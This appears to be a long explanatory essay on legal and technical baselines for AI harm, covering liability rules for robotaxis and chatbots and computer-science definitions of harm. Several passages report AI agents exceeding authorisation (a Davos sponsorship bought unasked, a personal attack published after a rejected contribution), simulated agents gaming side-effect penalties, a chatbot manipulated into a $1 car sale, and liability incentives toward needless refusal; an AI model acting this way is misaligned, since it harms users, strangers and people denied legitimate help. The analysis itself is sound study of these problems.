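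This would leave injured passengers to rely on their own insurance, which many people would find hard to accept. Shavell's result also applies to crashes between two self-driving cars, where the passengers of both cars pay for the system. Pedestrians don't pay a charge per mile, so making manufacturers liable to them would still give buyers a reason to want safer cars. In the example of A and B, where all the victims are strangers, strict liability favours the safer design.

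Companies that build on someone else's AI model may pass liability along in a similar way. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a provider that charges other firms to use its AI model. Making the provider liable for accidents directly encourages it to spend on safety, but can also discourage that spending by making the business less profitable. In one case, the two effects leave safety spending and everyone's profits unchanged, and the provider charges higher fees. Making the provider liable may therefore achieve little if the firms that buy from it already faced the same incentive.

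### Credit for injuries prevented

If full liability fails because the developer receives nothing for preventing injuries, the government could pay it to prevent them. The developer would receive $1 million for each injury that human drivers would have caused and pay $1 million for each injury its system caused. It would end up with $90 million from A and $96 million from B, so it would release B.

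The government has to pay the credit in cash for this to work. If the credit can only reduce what a developer owes, preventing another injury saves the developer no money once it owes nothing. The $100 million credit would cancel A's $40 million bill or B's $25 million bill, and the rest would be worthless. The developer would be left with $30 million from A or $21 million from B, as it was when courts used the human rate, so it would release A.

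A full credit would be expensive and hard to calculate. The government would need to know how many injuries human drivers would have caused, and the two estimates for San Francisco described earlier would produce credits that differed more than fivefold. It would also need to know which passengers would otherwise have taken the train.

The credit doesn't have to be exact. It is $100 million whichever system the developer chooses, so it affects only whether the developer releases anything, while full liability makes B more attractive than A. In this example, any fixed grant above $4 million would therefore be enough, which supports Weil's preference for combining strict liability with subsidies. A fixed grant works less well if the designs differ in benefits the developer isn't paid for, as when one chatbot answers medical questions and another refuses.

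Courts could instead reduce damages. Ariel Porat and the legal economist Robert Cooter have argued that doctors, who give patients benefits they are not fully paid for, should sometimes pay less than the full cost of the harm they cause. If the developer had to pay 70% of the cost of every injury, it would earn $2 million with A and $3.5 million with B, so it would release B without a grant.

| Rule | Profit with A | Profit with B | Developer releases |
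|---|---|---|---|
| Full liability, with a $100 million credit paid in cash | $90 million | $96 million | B |
| Full liability, with a credit that can only cancel what it owes | $30 million | $21 million | A |
| Full liability, with a fixed $10 million grant | $0 | $6 million | B |
| Pays 70% of the cost of every injury | $2 million | $3.5 million | B |
| Pays 50% of the cost of every injury | $10 million | $8.5 million | A |

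The discount has to leave the developer paying between 60% and 84% of the harm. If the developer pays less, A becomes more profitable, and if it pays more, it releases neither. Victims would also bear the rest of their losses unless someone else compensated them.

### The people whom a worse choice happens to save

A careless choice often protects some people while endangering others. Porat (2011), in *Misalignments in Tort Law*, gives the example of a doctor who carelessly chooses a treatment with a 1% chance of causing $50,000 of harm to a patient's left arm. The better treatment had a 1% chance of causing $40,000 of harm to the right arm. If he makes this mistake with 100 patients, on average one suffers $50,000 of harm, while another avoids $40,000. His mistakes add $10,000 of harm overall, but he has to pay $50,000.

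The same thing could happen with A and B. In the table above, a developer that releases A pays for 15 injuries. This is right if the 25 people whom B would have hit are all among the 40 whom A hits. But two driving systems may make different mistakes. If B would have hit 25 other people, each of A's 40 victims would have been unhurt with B. The developer then has to pay $40 million, although choosing A added only 15 injuries.

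Porat would reduce damages to reflect the risks that the careless choice lowered. Each of the 40 victims would receive 37.5% of her losses, for a total of $15 million. The developer would still prefer B, and it would no longer pay more than the harm its choice added. Porat applies the same reasoning to a driver who speeds to get a wounded man to hospital and hits a pedestrian. If the extra speed raised the danger to pedestrians by 500 and lowered the danger to the passenger by 400, the driver would owe a fifth of the pedestrian's losses.

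This seems hard on the pedestrian, who gains nothing from the passenger's improved chances. The philosopher Jules Coleman replied that tort law has its own standard for what should match what, and that none of Porat's examples reveals a real problem in it. Porat's arithmetic is persuasive about incentives, but a court also has to explain to a woman with $1 million of injuries why she should receive $375,000.

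### Paying for everything or only for the added harm

Many economic models of negligence assume that a careless company pays for every accident that follows, including those that better care would not have prevented. Its costs then jump when it falls just below the required standard. For example, if courts require a system to cause no more than 25 injuries and damages are $1 million per injury, a company pays nothing for 25 injuries but $26 million for 26.

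If the company pays only for the harm its carelessness added, the jump disappears, and the company with 26 injuries pays $1 million. Porat credits the legal scholars Mark Grady and Marcel Kahan with showing that negligence works this way when courts apply the causation rules properly. Ben-Shahar illustrates the point with *City of Piqua v. Morris* (1918), in which the defendant had failed to take adequate measures against floods. The flood was so severe that adequate measures would not have held it back, so the failure made no difference.

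The distinction doesn't matter much if courts never make mistakes, because the developer releases B under either rule and pays nothing. It matters more if a court wrongly believes that the developer could easily have built a system with only 20 injuries. If the developer has to pay for all the harm, B costs it $25 million in damages and makes a loss, so it releases neither system. If it pays only for the added harm, B costs it $5 million in damages and still earns $16 million.

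However, the gentler rule works less well if courts often miss carelessness. Suppose a court might not recognise that B was feasible when the developer released A. If the developer would pay for all 40 injuries, a 23% chance that the court will recognise this is enough to make it prefer B. If it would pay only for the extra 15, the chance has to be above 60%. A developer that expects to persuade most juries that B was impractical will release A, and comparing designs will have no advantage over using the human rate.

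Making developers pay only for the added harm also works when their costs differ. Suppose B would cost a small company $20 million more than A, rather than $9 million. That is more than the $15 million of injuries B would prevent, so society is better off if the company releases A. If releasing A means paying for all 40 injuries, the company builds B anyway to avoid the bill. If it means paying only for the extra 15, the company releases A. Miceli (2006) derived a similar general rule, in which the law sets a very high standard of care and liability rises gradually as a defendant falls further below it.

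A court can also go wrong by treating several improvements as one. *Accidents and Aggregates* describes a cricket ball that flies out of a club's unfenced ground at a height of seven feet ten inches and hits a pedestrian. An eight-foot fence would have cost $1,000 and prevented $1,200 in accident losses, so the club seems careless. But most of that saving might have come from the first six feet, and a six-foot fence would not have stopped this ball.

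B could be a similar bundle. Suppose $3 million of its extra cost pays for a better night camera that prevents 12 injuries, and $6 million pays for heavy-rain software that prevents three. Together they are worth having, but the rain software costs twice what it saves. The best system is A with the camera, which is worth $99 million to society. A court that asks only whether the developer should have built B would make the developer pay for crashes in the rain, and so encourage it to buy the rain software anyway.

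The more-likely-than-not rule creates another jump in liability, since the maker of the companion chatbot described earlier pays nothing unless the chatbot more than doubles the risk. Porat points out that a company that can foresee paying nothing has no reason to take precautions. He suggests courts could choose from a few rough levels of liability, such as 25%, 50% and 75%, rather than calculate exact shares. This would be less accurate than full proportional liability but much cheaper.

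*Causation and Care in Tort Law* (Hylton, 2015) concludes that the causation requirement can lead to too much care or too little, depending on how likely other events are to intervene. The amount of damages can also distort care. Courts base awards partly on lost earnings, so injuring someone with a low income usually costs a company less. If the average award in a poor neighbourhood were $500,000, a developer that had to pay for A's 15 extra injuries would owe $7.5 million there. That is less than B's extra cost, so the developer would use A. Porat argues that companies will take less care towards poorer people wherever they can tell in advance whom they are likely to injure.

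### When the harm is larger than the company

None of these rules works as intended if the developer can't pay. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with assets of less than $1 trillion that can release a model in one of two ways. Each carries a 1% risk of catastrophe, but a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion with one release and $5 trillion with the other, which is more profitable. Under strict liability, either catastrophe would bankrupt the company, so it has no financial reason to choose the safer release.

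He argues that negligence is better in such cases because a careful company has some chance of persuading a jury that it should pay nothing. The company's lawyers can tell its managers that better testing might save the company, an argument they could not make under strict liability. The incentive is real but may be small compared with the danger. If the company has $9 billion and a safer release improves its chance of escaping liability by ten percentage points, that improvement is worth $900 million to the company on average, while the safer release reduces the expected harm by $40 billion.

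Another of Ramakrishnan's examples shows the limits of both rules. A company with $5 billion could cause a $200 billion catastrophe. The risk is 2% without precautions, and the company can choose one of three safety programmes.

| Safety programme | Cost | Remaining risk | Expected harm to others | Expected loss of the company's assets if it is always liable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million |
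| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million |

The comprehensive programme is clearly best for society, but under strict liability the company chooses the basic one because it costs the company least. Including the expected loss, the basic programme costs it $60 million, the advanced programme $75 million and the comprehensive programme $205 million.

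Under negligence, the company could choose the advanced programme. If juries always found the basic programme careless and never found the advanced one careless, the company would spend $50 million to avoid an expected cost of $60 million. But negligence cannot make the comprehensive programme worthwhile to a company that cares only about money. Even if juries never found that programme careless, it would cost $200 million, which is more than the $60 million expected cost of the basic programme if juries always found it careless. Ramakrishnan's own figures therefore contradict his suggestion that negligence would also encourage the company to adopt the comprehensive programme.

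Compulsory insurance could help, because a company pays premiums before any catastrophe happens. An insurer that covered the whole $200 billion would have to charge about $2 billion if the company ran the basic programme, but only about $200 million if it ran the comprehensive one. The company would then choose the comprehensive programme. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) recommends requiring the largest AI developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a specialised insurer that they own jointly. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, though that company did not fund the research.

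Insurance can also make companies less careful, since the insurer pays for their accidents. It reduces harm only if the insurer can tell which developers are more dangerous and charge them more. That would be difficult for a kind of catastrophe that has never happened, and no ordinary insurer could easily pay $200 billion.

Another advantage of insurers may be that they can share the cost of research. Suppose B's $9 million is a one-off research cost, and two developers each serve half the market. Each would save only $7.5 million in liability by moving from A to B, so neither would pay for the research alone. If they split the cost, each would pay $4.5 million and have a net saving of $3 million. Trout notes that American car insurers jointly fund an institute that develops safety technology and rates how well cars protect people in crashes.

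### What developers have actually done

There is very little direct evidence that liability has changed what AI developers build or release. The economic models show what a company would do if it calculated its costs correctly and cared only about profit. They can't show how much real developers respond to liability, and Trout lists several reasons to expect developers to miscalculate, including overconfident founders and a race for customers.

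In *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability*, Marchant and Bazzi (2020) called manufacturers' worries about liability one of the greatest obstacles to releasing self-driving cars sooner, but did not measure how much delay those worries caused. Waymo now runs driverless taxis in several cities, so existing law has not stopped the most successful company, though it may have slowed others.

Some AI companies have changed their products quickly after an embarrassing failure. Haykel describes how Amazon updated Alexa in 2021 after the assistant suggested that a child touch a penny to the exposed prongs of a half-inserted plug. In 2023, a Chevrolet dealership disabled its chatbot after users got it to agree to sell a $70,000 car for $1. Both changes followed bad publicity rather than a court award. Developers had few awards to respond to, since no American jury held Tesla liable for a crash involving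 Autopilot until August 2025.

Changes to chatbots offer slightly better evidence. OpenAI announced parental controls for ChatGPT about a week after Adam Raine's parents sued it. Character.AI, which faced several lawsuits over harm to teenagers, said in October 2025 that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. The lawsuits probably contributed to these decisions, but journalists, parents and regulators were also pressing the companies to act, so we can't tell how much the prospect of paying damages mattered.

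At least one developer has also considered the opposite danger. In a passage Ramakrishnan quotes, Anthropic's document on how its Claude models should behave says that they should give people real information rather than "overly cautious advice driven by fear of liability". This does not show that liability has made other chatbots refuse more questions.

Evidence from other industries is mixed. Trout finds strong evidence that companies too poor to pay for environmental damage take less care, and cites Judson Boomhower's 2019 study of drilling companies as showing that compulsory insurance can help. The evidence is much less clear for ordinary products. Some studies find that greater liability has little or no effect on safety, and it can either increase or reduce innovation.

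One reason may be that customers already care about dangers to themselves. If the people whom A and B injured were passengers who understood the risks, they would pay $15 million more for B, and the developer would build it even without the threat of a lawsuit. Pedestrians aren't customers, so they can't influence the developer this way. Liability should therefore matter most for harm to outsiders and for dangers that customers can't see.

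Lawsuits can also affect companies through publicity. Ramakrishnan cites research suggesting that reputational damage often deters companies more than the money they have to pay, and that private lawsuits have helped prompt car recalls. If this is true of AI developers, the baseline matters partly because it affects what comes out in court. A claimant who has to prove carelessness has more reason to look for evidence of ignored warnings than one who only has to show that the system injured her.

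Better evidence may come from Europe once its new product liability rules apply. Researchers could compare the safeguards and release dates of the same chatbots in Europe and America. They would have to separate the effect of liability from the effects of Europe's other AI laws. The comparison could also miss changes that a company makes in both places because it sells one version everywhere.

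## Choosing a baseline for an AI agent's own decisions

Courts choose a baseline after an injury, but an AI agent meant to avoid harming people needs one before it acts. It can tell whether an action would make somebody worse off only by comparing it with something else it could do. Computer scientists have therefore faced many of the same problems as lawyers, and have proposed definitions that an agent could use to calculate harm.

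### Harm compared with a default action

Developers often train an agent to pursue good outcomes, such as a high survival rate among patients. In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) argue that outcomes alone leave out something doctors care about. They imagine a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. Another cures 80% but kills the other 20% through an unforeseeable allergic reaction.

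With either treatment, 80 patients in 100 survive. The 20 who die after the first treatment would have died without it, but 10 of the 20 who die after the second would have recovered untreated.

| Per 100 patients | First treatment | Second treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Survive | 80 | 80 |
| Survive, but would have died untreated (benefit) | 30 | 40 |
| Die, but would have survived untreated (harm) | 0 | 10 |

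For each person, the harm is

max(0, *U*(default action) − *U*(action taken))

where *U* is how well the person fares. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person, so the agent has to average over the ways she might have fared under the default action. This is the philosophers' comparative account of harm with two changes. The designer names the alternative instead of leaving "without the event" open, and a benefit counts as zero harm rather than negative harm. The 40 patients whom the second treatment saves therefore can't cancel out the 10 whom it kills.

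The designer can then make the agent subtract λ times the harm from the value of each option, where λ sets how strongly the agent avoids harm. The agent is indifferent between the two treatments if λ is zero and chooses the first if λ is any higher.

Richens and colleagues tried this on a statistical model of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. In the model, a dose below the most effective one cut the expected harm by 90% and the average benefit by only 2%. They calculated these figures from trial data rather than testing the dose choice on patients. The calculation relies on assumptions about how the same patient would have responded to a different dose, which no trial can observe.

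They also prove a general result about agents that ignore such comparisons because their objective depends only on the circumstances, what the agent does and what happens. For any such objective, people's responses to the agent's actions could change so that the best policy by that objective can include needless harm. Harm is needless if another option would have been less harmful and at least as good for the person on average. Retraining the agent after the change doesn't solve the problem. The proof requires only a default action, two other options, and people whose welfare depends partly on the outcome.

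For example, a designer could tell the agent to count a death after the second treatment as worse than a death after the first. The agent would then choose the first treatment, as it should. But suppose the manufacturers change both drugs, so that the first now causes the fatal allergic reactions and the second is harmless. The agent would keep choosing the first, because the designer penalized the use of a particular drug rather than the harm.

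The result shows that a bad change exists but not that one is likely, so it is less alarming than it sounds. If an agent always chooses the option that is best for patients on average, it can do needless harm only when two options tie for best, as the treatments do here.

### The default determines who counts as harmed

Richens and colleagues leave the choice of default to whoever is asking the question. In the treatment example, this choice makes a large difference.

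| What the doctor does | Patients harmed per 100, if the default is no treatment | Patients harmed per 100, if the default is the first treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Gives no treatment | 0 | 30 |
| Gives the first treatment | 0 | 0 |
| Gives the second treatment | 10 | 16 |

A doctor who ought to give the first treatment but gives nothing harms 30 patients in 100, while a passer-by who has no duty to treat them and does nothing harms nobody. The law makes a similar distinction, since people generally have no duty to rescue strangers. But the formula doesn't determine whether an agent is more like the doctor or the passer-by, so the designer has to decide that first.

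Choosing inaction as the default also makes standing by look safe. Suppose only the second treatment is available. For every 100 patients, giving it is worth 80 − 10λ and leaving them alone is worth 50, so the agent treats them only if λ is below 3. If λ is above 3, the agent treats nobody, and 50 patients die instead of 20. Richens and colleagues used λ values of 10 and 100 in their drug calculation.

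### Harm compared with a default level of welfare

In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) use a default utility as the baseline, which is a level of welfare rather than an action. They define an action as harming someone if it leaves her below that level and choosing it over some alternative caused her to be worse off. For example, a customer who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where the waiter could expect one, but not in a country where nobody expects tips.

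Beckers and colleagues also use a broader test of causation than the but-for test, called actual causation. It lets us keep some facts as they really were while we imagine that the action didn't happen. Suppose a robotaxi hits a pedestrian whom the car behind would otherwise have hit a moment later. We can keep the fact that the second car did not hit him. Without the robotaxi he would then have been unhurt, so the robotaxi harmed him. Richens and colleagues can reach the same answer by ignoring the robotaxi's effect on the second car, but Beckers and colleagues object that this approach has no general rule for which effects to ignore.

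The main example in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* is a self-driving car that is eight seconds from hitting a stationary car on a highway. The manufacturer assumes that the driver, Bob, needs ten seconds to take over, so the car steers into the safety fence and injures him. Hitting the stationary car would have injured him much more severely. If the default action is to do nothing, the car benefited Bob. But if the default level of welfare is being uninjured, the car harmed him, because he would have been fine if it had hit neither the fence nor the other car. Beckers and colleagues do not call this "strict" harm, since doing nothing would have been worse, and the manufacturer can use that to justify the car's choice.

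Bob replies that if the car had alerted him, he could have swerved around the obstacle. If he is right and alerting him counts as an option, he did suffer strict harm. The answer therefore depends partly on which options the manufacturer gave the car, and a court comparing designs could ask whether the manufacturer should have given it more.

Beckers and colleagues think a doctor clearly harms a patient if she follows the guidelines and prescribes a drug that causes a rare reaction far worse than the original illness. They argue that the definition in *Counterfactual harm* misses this harm because the obvious default is the guideline treatment, which the doctor gave. Richens and colleagues reply that the default need not be the proper thing to do. They say we should compare the drug with no treatment to find out what it did, and compare the doctor's decision with standard practice to find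 out whether her negligence did harm. This is a good reply, and courts similarly use different comparisons for causation and breach.

A deeper disagreement concerns the first treatment in the original example. Of every 100 patients who receive it, 20 die, and 16 of those would have survived the second treatment. Under the definition by Beckers and colleagues, the first treatment harmed those 16 if the default is survival, because an available alternative would have saved them. Of the 20 who die after the second treatment, 16 would likewise have survived the first, so the two treatments are equally harmful by this count.

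Richens and colleagues think this comparison suits a doctor who can tell in advance how each patient will respond, but not someone deciding which medicine is more dangerous. They seem right about the example, because no doctor could have identified the 16 patients beforehand.

They also object that actual causation can attribute harm to people who made no difference to the outcome. In their example, an officer ought to rescue a drowning soldier but stays on the bank. One enemy sniper will shoot the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and another will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The second sniper kills him. Actual causation lets us hold fixed the fact that the first sniper never fired. On that assumption, a rescue would have saved the soldier, so the officer counts as having harmed him, even though the soldier would have died whatever the officer did. A court would probably treat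 the officer like the hospital in *Barnett*, which was careless but could not have saved its patient.

### Penalising side effects

An agent told to fetch coffee shouldn't break a vase on the way, even if nobody mentioned the vase. One solution is to penalise the agent for changing its surroundings more than its task requires. The designer then needs a baseline to measure change against. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), Victoria Krakovna and colleagues compared three baselines in simple simulated worlds.

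The simplest baseline is the state of the world when the agent started. However, this baseline gives the agent an incentive to prevent changes that have other causes. In one simulation, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a person who wants to eat it. Eating the sushi would change the world permanently, so the agent takes it off the belt.

Another possible baseline is the world as it would have been if the agent had never acted. With this baseline, the agent leaves the sushi alone, but it has a reason to undo its own good work. In another simulation, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase that is about to fall off the end of a belt. Because the vase would have broken without the agent, the agent puts it back on the belt after collecting the reward.

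The third baseline compares each action with doing nothing from that moment on. Once the agent has rescued the vase, doing nothing leaves it safe, so putting it back in danger counts as new damage. This baseline avoids both errors, but it works badly when doing nothing is dangerous. For example, if an agent driving on a winding road stops steering, the car crashes. The agent therefore receives no penalty for spilling a passenger's coffee, because the crash would have spilled it too.

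Krakovna and colleagues suggest that following the road would be a better default for the car, but they point out that such a default is hard to define for every task. Following the road is also roughly what a competent driver would do, so this solution brings back the human baseline.

### What an agent's behaviour reveals

Even if a designer gives an agent a definition of harm, observers may be unable to tell from its behaviour how much harm it expects to cause. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, study an agent that always chooses what its internal model of the world predicts will go best. They assume that it correctly predicts the effects of its actions in the conditions where people have observed it. They prove that even then, observers can only work out a range for the harm the agent believes it is causing.

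In the treatment example, observers see that 80 in 100 treated patients survive, compared with 50 in 100 untreated ones. A treatment that harms nobody could produce these figures, but so could one that, for every 100 patients treated, kills 20 who would otherwise have recovered. The agent could believe either, or anything in between.

An agent's choices are even harder to predict under new conditions. Bellot and colleagues describe a medical agent that chooses between two treatments, and two internal models that would each explain everything observers have seen. Doctors then start giving the patients another drug that fixes their blood pressure at a certain level. Under one model, the first treatment now works 20% of the time and the second 80%, while under the other the figures are 80% and 40%. Observers therefore cannot tell which treatment the agent will choose. If they know that something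 about the patients has changed but not how, they cannot rule out any choice.

A good test record is therefore limited evidence of how an agent will treat people in a different setting. Observing the agent in more settings narrows down how it might behave elsewhere, and examining its internal workings, which these results don't cover, can also help. The problem is smaller for an expert witness after an accident, because the witness can often rerun the same version of the agent in the situation that led to the injury.

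### How legal baselines could affect agents

A developer may design its agents partly to avoid liability, so the baseline courts use could influence how the agents behave. Suppose an agent runs an old man's house and notices that his speech is slurred. He may be having a stroke or just be drunk. The agent can do nothing, ask him some questions, contact a nurse, or call an ambulance whose crew might have to break down the door.

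If the developer has to pay only when the man ends up worse off than he would have been without the agent, the developer has a reason to train the agent to stand by. Without the agent he would have been alone, so its silence usually cannot make him worse off, whereas a false alarm could leave him with a broken door. For an agent that answers questions, standing by means refusing to answer.

If courts compare the agent with a careful human carer, its developer has a reason to make it imitate one or pass the decision to a person. Contacting the nurse would be sensible here, though it might waste valuable minutes. The agent might also detect a stroke from changes in the man's voice that no carer could hear. The developer would gain little in court from using that ability, because a carer would have missed the stroke too.

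If courts compare designs, the developer has a reason to copy its rivals' safeguards. Suppose other companies' agents would ask the man to raise both arms, and would call an ambulance if he couldn't. A claimant could use this as evidence that the safeguard was practical. She could also propose a safeguard that nobody sells yet, but she would find it harder to show that it would have worked.

These effects are predictions. Researchers have observed the sushi and vase errors in simulated agents, but there is much less evidence about how real developers respond to liability.

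### Training the model to refuse or checking the user

Ramakrishnan predicts a similar distortion if developers are vicariously liable for their models' carelessness. A developer might then train its model to refuse suspicious requests, even if it would prevent more cyberattacks by checking users' identities and giving approved users a version that readily helps with such requests.

Suppose 100 attackers try to use the model, with the following invented results.

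| | Training the model to refuse | Checking identities |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers stopped | 70 | 90 |
| Attackers helped | 30 | 10 |
| Cases in which the model was careless | 5 | 10 |

The model that can refuse helps 30 attackers, but 25 of them tell stories that would have fooled a careful person, so a court would call the model careless in only five cases. The other version helps only ten attackers, but it asks no questions, so a court might call it careless in all ten cases. A developer that pays damages only when its model is careless would therefore train the model to refuse, even though this leads to three times as many attacks. The developer would also lose the chance to give verified security researchers a more useful tool.

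Ordinary negligence law would correct some of this. The victims of the other 25 attacks could argue that a careful developer would have checked identities. But they would have to prove it, while liability for the model's own carelessness would be more automatic. The developer might therefore still prefer refusals.

### The "Reasonable Agent" standard

In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) proposes a standard that focuses on the product around the model. In a case first reported by the *New York Times*, Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He couldn't pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

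Yao would compare what the agent did with what its user had authorised. Heyneman wanted access to Davos but had not agreed to buy it this way. Under Yao's "Reasonable Agent" standard, a developer takes reasonable care if it builds in four kinds of safeguard:

- The agent describes any high-risk action and obtains the user's confirmation before taking it. High-risk actions include those that are irreversible, affect other people, or have serious financial or legal consequences.
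- It shows its sources and how uncertain it is when someone might rely on its advice.
- It checks during long tasks that it is still pursuing what the user wants.
- The company that controls the records keeps a log of instructions, actions and approvals that nobody can secretly alter.

Under this standard, a court would look for specific features, which is easier than judging an AI system's reasoning. Despite the standard's name, the court would not have to decide whether the agent itself was reasonable. If the logs were missing or incomplete, the court could presume against the company that should have kept them.

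Some of these features already exist. The coding agents Claude Code and Codex can ask for approval before riskier operations, such as running commands or using the network. Yao points out that these checks address technical risk. An agent could ask before editing a file but not before publishing an accusation about a stranger. In February 2026, a software maintainer reported that an agent had published a personal attack on him after its code contribution was rejected. The agent's operator reportedly had not read the post before it was published.

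Yao would also use the logs to decide who pays. If the agent took the harmful step to pursue the user's goal, as in Davos, the developer may be liable for allowing it without a spending limit or a confirmation step. The user may share the fault if he knowingly gave the agent broad authority to make payments. If the agent abandoned the user's goal, Yao would release the user from liability and hold the developer strictly liable for a defective design.

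This could help in a case where Ramakrishnan thinks vicarious liability would work poorly. He imagines that someone sends an agent to buy party supplies online, and the agent defrauds a stranger in an unrelated conversation. Employers usually aren't liable for what employees do entirely outside their jobs, so the stranger might have no claim based on the agent's wrong. Yao's rule would make the developer responsible, but product liability generally doesn't cover purely financial losses, so that part of the law might have to change too.

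Nobody has yet tested whether the standard would reduce harm. Yao acknowledges that users may get used to confirmation requests and stop reading them. This habit would also weaken their legal claims when an agent fails to ask, because a user who approves everything would probably have approved the harmful action too. Confirmation protects strangers even less, since the person being asked may not care about them.

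### Agents that follow the law

Another proposal is to make the law the agent's standard. In a 2025 article, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues called for "law-following AI", meaning agents that developers design to obey a broad set of laws even when users tell them not to. For example, if a user told such an agent to make his business profitable by any means, it would refuse to commit fraud. O'Keefe and his colleagues argued that the law could give AI agents duties without giving them rights or treating them as people.

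The agent would then compare its options with lawful conduct rather than with doing nothing. This baseline discourages standing by when the law requires action, such as warning customers about a dangerous product. It also protects strangers better than asking the user for permission does.

The idea works best for clear rules, such as a ban on hacking into other people's computers. It gives less guidance when the law requires "reasonable care", because the agent then has to work out what a careful person would do. The law also permits a great deal of indifference. If the agent in the old man's home had no legal duty to look after him, it could follow every law and still do nothing to help when he had his stroke.
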